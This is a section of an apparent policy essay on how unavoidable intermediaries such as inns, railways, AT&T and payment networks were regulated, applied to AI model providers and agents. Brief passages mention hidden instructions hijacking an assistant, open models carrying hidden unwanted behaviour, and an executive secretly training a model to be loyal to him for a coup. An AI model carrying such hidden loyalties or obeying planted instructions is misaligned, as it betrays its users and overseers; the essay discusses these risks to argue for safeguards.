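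## How unavoidable intermediaries have been regulated, opened or bypassed

AI companies that agreed not to supply a would-be dictator would be committing to refuse a customer, but governments have more often had to make intermediaries accept customers they wanted to refuse. English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century, according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University. A traveller who reached the only inn at nightfall had little choice but to stay there.

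Courts applied a similar rule to ferrymen and carters, whom lawyers call common carriers. A common carrier must accept anyone who can pay a reasonable price and must treat similar customers alike. American railways ignored the second duty for years by giving secret discounts to large shippers such as Standard Oil. Congress banned unjust discrimination by railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and made telephone companies common carriers in 1910.

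A regulator has to decide what counts as reasonable, and established firms can use that regulator to their own advantage. In 1935, when lorries were taking freight from the railways, Congress put road haulage under the railway regulator. A new haulier then needed a permit, and existing hauliers and railways could object to it. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, the number of licensed hauliers roughly doubled within ten years.

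### When courts order a firm to share

Antitrust courts can also order access under the essential facilities doctrine, which lawyers built on the St. Louis terminals case. Its best-known version comes from a 1983 appeals court decision in MCI's case against AT&T. AT&T had refused to give MCI's long-distance service proper connections to the local networks that reached people's homes. The court asked whether a monopolist controlled the facility, whether a competitor could reasonably build its own, whether the monopolist had refused access, and whether the monopolist could have provided it. MCI won on this point because it could not realistically build a second set of lines to every American home.

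The Supreme Court has never adopted the essential facilities doctrine, and its decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made the doctrine hard to invoke. A customer of a rival telephone company sued because Verizon had given rivals poor access to its local network. The Court saw no need for the doctrine where a regulator could already order access. It added that firms may invest less if they must share what they build, and that judges are poorly placed to set the terms of sharing.

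An AI start-up that lost access to one model would probably fail the 1983 test anyway, because it could use another company's model. European law sets a lower threshold. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that Google could be abusing its position by keeping an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, its system for car screens, even though the app could survive without that access.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

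In 1913 the US government sued AT&T over its purchases of independent telephone companies. To avoid a court fight, AT&T promised to let independents connect to its long-distance lines, stop buying competing telephone companies, and sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union. Its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, made these promises in a letter to the attorney general that December.

The third promise let many people in small towns call distant cities for the first time. But an independent had to build a line to AT&T's network and meet its technical standards, and its customers usually paid ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. The promise did not cover local calls, so many businesses still needed two telephones.

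Access to AT&T's lines also weakened the independents' own long-distance networks, which had begun to form a second route across the country. The government later let AT&T buy telephone exchanges if it sold an equal number of telephones elsewhere, so the two sides could swap territory until each had a local monopoly. By the 1930s AT&T's companies had about four-fifths of American telephones. The commitment gave the independents access to AT&T's lines but did not change the network effect that pulled each town towards a single system.

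### A neutrality rule for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan want to apply a version of common carriage to companies that sell access to their AI models. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. The rule would also cover the provider's own products and those of companies it has invested in. Providers could still sell faster service at a higher price if anyone could buy it, and could refuse customers who break the law, work for hostile countries or misuse the model for fraud. They could not charge customers for switching or for using several models.

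The proposal grew partly out of Anthropic's decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude, which Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented. They give other examples. According to press reports in January 2026, Anthropic limited its competitor xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, a coding tool that was Anthropic's customer. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, a legal AI company, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey's competitors worse, though this example doesn't show that it has done so.

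Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that even with frequent changes of leader, AI could become a "serial monopoly", in which each company dominates for a few months after releasing a new model. A start-up that loses access during those months may not survive until another company takes the lead. The changes of leader on OpenRouter fit this description only loosely, because several companies usually had models good enough to use.

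Equal prices would not always protect competitors. Suppose running a model costs its provider $4 per user, and the provider charges every app $10, including its own. Each app costs another $3 to run, so a rival has to charge at least $13. If the provider sells its own app for $12, the app loses $1 per user after paying the access price, but the company as a whole makes $5. It would make $6 if the rival served that user, so it gives up $1 to keep the customer. A regulator would have to check whether the provider's app could cover its costs if it really paid the access price. And if no other model were good enough, the provider could charge everyone the same very high price, as the owners of the St. Louis terminals could have done after the court's ruling.

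If Anthropic had as little computing power to spare in June 2025 as it said, neutrality would have required it to slow Claude Code along with Windsurf. A provider that has to share new capacity with its competitors also has less reason to build it. The proposal covers model providers of every size, so even a small company with no power over anyone would have to meet its reporting requirements.

The rule could come from Congress, the Federal Trade Commission, a court remedy or a voluntary agreement. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer Congress, because new rules from the commission would certainly end up in court. The history of net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, supports their view. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down the latest federal version, finding that the regulator lacked the authority to impose it.

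### Selling the models that companies keep to themselves

A neutrality rule covers only models that a company already sells. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes that companies sell any model they use internally. This would stop the leading company from using a much better model to build weapons or outdo every competitor while the rest of the world had nothing comparable.

The law would also need to limit the price. A bridge open to everyone at a toll of $1 million is closed in practice, and a company could likewise charge more for its best model than almost anyone can pay.

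Security is a bigger problem. If the rule had applied in April 2026, Anthropic could not have used Claude Mythos Preview internally without also selling it to people who wanted to attack the software its partners were repairing. A narrower rule could require sales only to approved defenders, such as hospitals and software companies, but somebody would have to approve them. Companies could also avoid the duty to sell a dangerous model by not using it themselves. That might improve safety, though it would slow research on defences.

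Cotra considers another solution, keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks it conflicts with safety because companies in a close race have less time to make their models safe. It would also be hard to arrange.

### India's UPI and Brazil's Pix

A government can build a new route instead of regulating the old one. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by Indian banks, launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). UPI lets people use any participating app to send money directly from an account at one bank to an account at another. Brazil's central bank launched a similar system, Pix, in November 2020.

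UPI and Pix both grew quickly. UPI carried about 18 million payments in its first financial year and 186 billion in the year to March 2025, when it accounted for more than 80% of India's digital retail payments by number. Pix carried over 63 billion payments in 2024. That is roughly 300 per Brazilian, compared with nearly 130 UPI payments per Indian. In a central bank survey that year, about three-quarters of Brazilians said they used Pix, more than said they used cash.

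Brazil's central bank required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join its payment network from the start, rather than waiting for the network to grow. Early users could therefore pay almost anyone with a bank account.

Shops also got a cheaper alternative to cards. The Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that Pix cost Brazilian merchants 0.22% of a sale on average, compared with over 1% for debit cards and 2.2% for credit cards. India abolished merchants' fees for UPI in 2020 and instead subsidises the banks and payment apps that run it, with a budget of 15 billion rupees for 2024–25. A free public service gives private companies little reason to invest in a competing one.

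Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than 80% of UPI payments. In 2020 the payments corporation announced that no app could handle more than 30%, but it has repeatedly delayed enforcing the limit, and in December 2024 it moved the deadline to the end of 2026. Since every app reaches the same people, the leaders' position must come mainly from habit, marketing and an early start. A few AI agents could come to dominate in the same way, even if every agent could reach every shop.

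The shared system can itself become a chokepoint. When UPI failed several times in spring 2025, users could not avoid the outages by switching apps. In Brazil, thieves stole hundreds of millions of reais in mid-2025 through a company that connects smaller banks to Pix.

The nearest AI counterpart is a publicly funded model, such as Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025. But a leading AI model becomes outdated within months, so a government would have to keep paying for new ones, whereas moving money between accounts is much the same task as it was in 2016. A government could more easily copy UPI in the connections around a model, for example with a public system that stored the permissions people give AI agents to use their email, bank and shopping accounts. People could then switch agents and keep those permissions, just as Indians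 can switch payment apps and keep their bank accounts.

### Open-weight models as a way round

Open-weight models already offer a route round the leading AI providers, because their makers cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

Like the ford beside the toll bridge, this route can limit prices even if few customers use it. Suppose a leading model saves a firm $100 of staff time on each job, while an open-weight model saves $85 and costs $5 to run. The open model leaves the firm $80 better off, so if the leading provider charges more than $20 a job, the firm does better by switching.

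Nagle and Yue found that open models handled about a fifth of use on OpenRouter in 2025 but brought in only about 4% of revenue. Price explains most of this gap. Open models cost about 87% less to use, and at that discount a fifth of use would bring in only about 3% of revenue. The low use is harder to explain, because open models typically reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Some customers may have needed the extra performance. Others may not have tested an open model, or may have trusted a well-known company more.

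Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and they are still only some months behind. A model that is months old is good enough for a firm that summarises invoices, but it may not be for a bank whose attackers have a newer one.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, and American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. But Alibaba could stop releasing new versions, and the American government could restrict Chinese models, in which case firms would have to find and replace them, as defence contractors had to do with Claude. A model's maker could also have hidden unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

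Some open models also come with conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models requires the largest users to sign an agreement, which Meta could use to discriminate among them.

Open models also have drawbacks. Nobody can cut off the users of a downloaded model, even if they are criminals, and users can remove its safeguards. Cheap alternatives also reduce the profits that pay for training better models. Open models don't remove the hardware chokepoint either, because a large open model needs the same scarce chips as a closed one. A firm without a data centre will probably rent those chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

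### Taking data to another provider

Making it easier for customers to switch providers can lower prices even for those who stay. Until 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies had to give up its toll-free 800 number. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T's profit margins on toll-free services fell once customers could take their numbers with them.

An AI assistant's memory is harder to move than a telephone number, because nobody has agreed what it consists of. Anthropic's import tool transfers only a summary of it. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data they have provided, which would include their side of a conversation. That right does not clearly cover the assistant's inferences about them, such as that they are probably looking for a new job, though these may be the most useful part of the memory.

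The Digital Markets Act gives users a stronger right to move their data, but only from gatekeepers. According to the European Commission's first review of the act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), more than 40 companies, most of them small, were using this right to offer new services by April 2026. WhatsApp also has to exchange messages with competing services that request it, and at least one small European company has entered the market as a result. The review counts companies that use these rights but does not measure how many people changed provider because of them.

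Portability creates a security risk, since a thief who gets into an account can export years of private conversations at once. It also doesn't help people who never think of leaving.

### Connecting agents to phones and shops

Shared technical standards, or protocols, let different companies' agents use the same services. In December 2025 Anthropic handed its Model Context Protocol to a new foundation backed by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so that no single company would control it. Google had already done something similar with a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together.

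A protocol removes the technical work of connecting but does not oblige anyone to connect. Amazon can understand Muse's requests and still block them, much as Bell refused to connect independent telephone companies.

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out two binding orders from July that require Google to open Android and its search data to rivals. From July 2027, Android users in the EU will be able to wake a rival assistant with a spoken command and let it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. About 60% of the EU's smartphone users have an Android device. From January 2027, Google must also sell anonymised search data to other search engines and to providers of AI chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula.

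*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's argument that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone bypasses the phone's safety protections and risks a security catastrophe. An assistant that can act inside other apps can do damage there if someone tricks it with hidden instructions, but the same is true of Gemini, which already has this access. The orders include safeguards for privacy and security, and Google may assess the risks each buyer poses before it shares search data.

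Google appealed both orders in September (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). Google warned that sharing search data would cause "irreversible harm" (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). Even if the orders are upheld, Gemini will still be the default on many phones.

### How far EU law reaches the agents themselves

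The order on Android protects AI agents from Google. To protect a shop from an agent, the Commission would also have to name the agent's maker as a gatekeeper, and none of the 23 services it has designated is an AI assistant.

The act would most likely cover AI services through its category of "virtual assistants". Lawmakers had voice assistants such as Siri in mind, but they defined the term as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and gives access to other services. ICLE notes that some scholars think this definition already covers AI agents, while others want the EU to add a new category. In April, the Commission decided not to change the act and said it would consider whether some AI services are virtual assistants.

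The largest AI companies are unlikely to stay below the size thresholds of the EU's Digital Markets Act for long. The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users there.

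Counting business users is harder. For a virtual assistant, the act counts developers who have made their software available through it. An agent that only opens shops' websites and the thousands of businesses it visits may therefore depend on each other without any of those businesses counting as its business users.

If the Commission designated an agent as a virtual assistant, its owner could not rank its own products above others and would have to let users move their data. But the act's duty to offer businesses fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not virtual assistants, so some of the strongest protections would depend on which label the Commission chose. Under the virtual assistant label, a company that sold nothing of its own could still charge every shop a high fee to reach its users.

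ICLE similarly objects that the act mainly targets companies that favour their own products, whereas a new AI company could become a gatekeeper without having its own shop or phone. It also warns that early rules could stop developers from experimenting before anyone knows how the market will work, although it accepts that waiting could let new gatekeepers become entrenched. The act already lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper if it expects the company to gain a lasting position soon.

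ChatGPT now faces stricter rules under another law, the Digital Services Act. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function and pay for independent audits. The assessments and audits could reveal slanted answers, but these duties do not require OpenAI to connect with competitors or limit what it charges sellers.

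### Agents that owe loyalty to their users

A solicitor who acts for a house buyer may not secretly take money from the seller. Lawyers call this a duty of loyalty, and some want to extend it to technology companies. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. The case for such duties is stronger for an AI agent, because it spends its user's money as well as taking up their attention.

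Until 2013, many British financial advisers earned commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. The regulator then banned commission on new investment advice and made advisers charge their clients directly. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. But several large banks stopped advising customers with small savings, who were unwilling to pay a visible fee even though they had already been paying through commission.

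Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, one for $40 and the other for $45 with a $5 commission to the agent's owner. A loyal agent would buy the $40 kettle. Its owner would lose the commission and might charge users a subscription instead, which some people could not afford. A regulator could check compliance by changing the commission at random and seeing whether the agent's choices changed, much as the ACES study varied prices and labels.

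Loyalty changes who benefits from an agent's power over sellers, but does not remove that power. In the earlier example, each user was worth $10 to a seller who could reach them only through one assistant. A perfectly loyal assistant could threaten to shop elsewhere unless the seller gave each user a $9 discount. Users would gain, but the seller would be barely better off than if the assistant had kept the money. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made a related objection to Balkin's idea, arguing that it would leave the largest companies' market power intact and distract from measures to reduce it.

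An agent also needs limits on its loyalty, or it would help its user commit fraud. Cotra's second proposal would require AI companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to set up controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. This would make it harder for an executive to use a secretly loyal model in a coup, but it would do less against a government that could rewrite the law first. Cotra accepts that an outside body would have to verify that both proposals were carried out, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

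### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Regulators use merger control to try to stop a chokepoint from forming or changing hands. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs most of Nvidia's competitors also use, for $40 billion. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those competitors back. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. Arm sold shares to the public in 2023 and still licenses its designs to companies across the industry.

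Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and hurt its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of December 4, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It has promised to keep Hugging Face independent and not to favour its own hardware over competing chips (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, EconoTimes, 2026).

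Nvidia would gain little by blocking downloads from Hugging Face, because model files are easy to copy and their makers could put them on another website within days. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a popular set of software tools for running models. If new models worked on Nvidia's chips on the day of release and on AMD's chips a month later, developers would have one more reason to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia could also see from Hugging Face's download records which models and companies were gaining users before anyone else could.

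Nvidia's promise covers the first of these dangers better than the second. A promise is also hard to enforce when the harm is a series of small delays, because an engineer can always find an innocent reason for them. Blocking the deal would avoid that problem but could deprive Hugging Face of money to improve its largely free service. Investors may also put less into such companies if they cannot expect to sell them to a large buyer.

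Besides this purchase, the department is asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from the start-up Groq, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report. 鲍 adds that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

Nvidia's deal with Groq also shows how a company can get much of what a merger would bring without buying another company. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives, and Stan reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. Google paid $2.4 billion for a similar deal with Windsurf in 2025, a few days before Cognition bought what was left of the company. Regulators can extend merger rules to such deals, but those rules will not cover a position that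 a company has built itself. Nvidia, for example, began developing CUDA, the software that keeps many developers on its chips, long before any of these deals.
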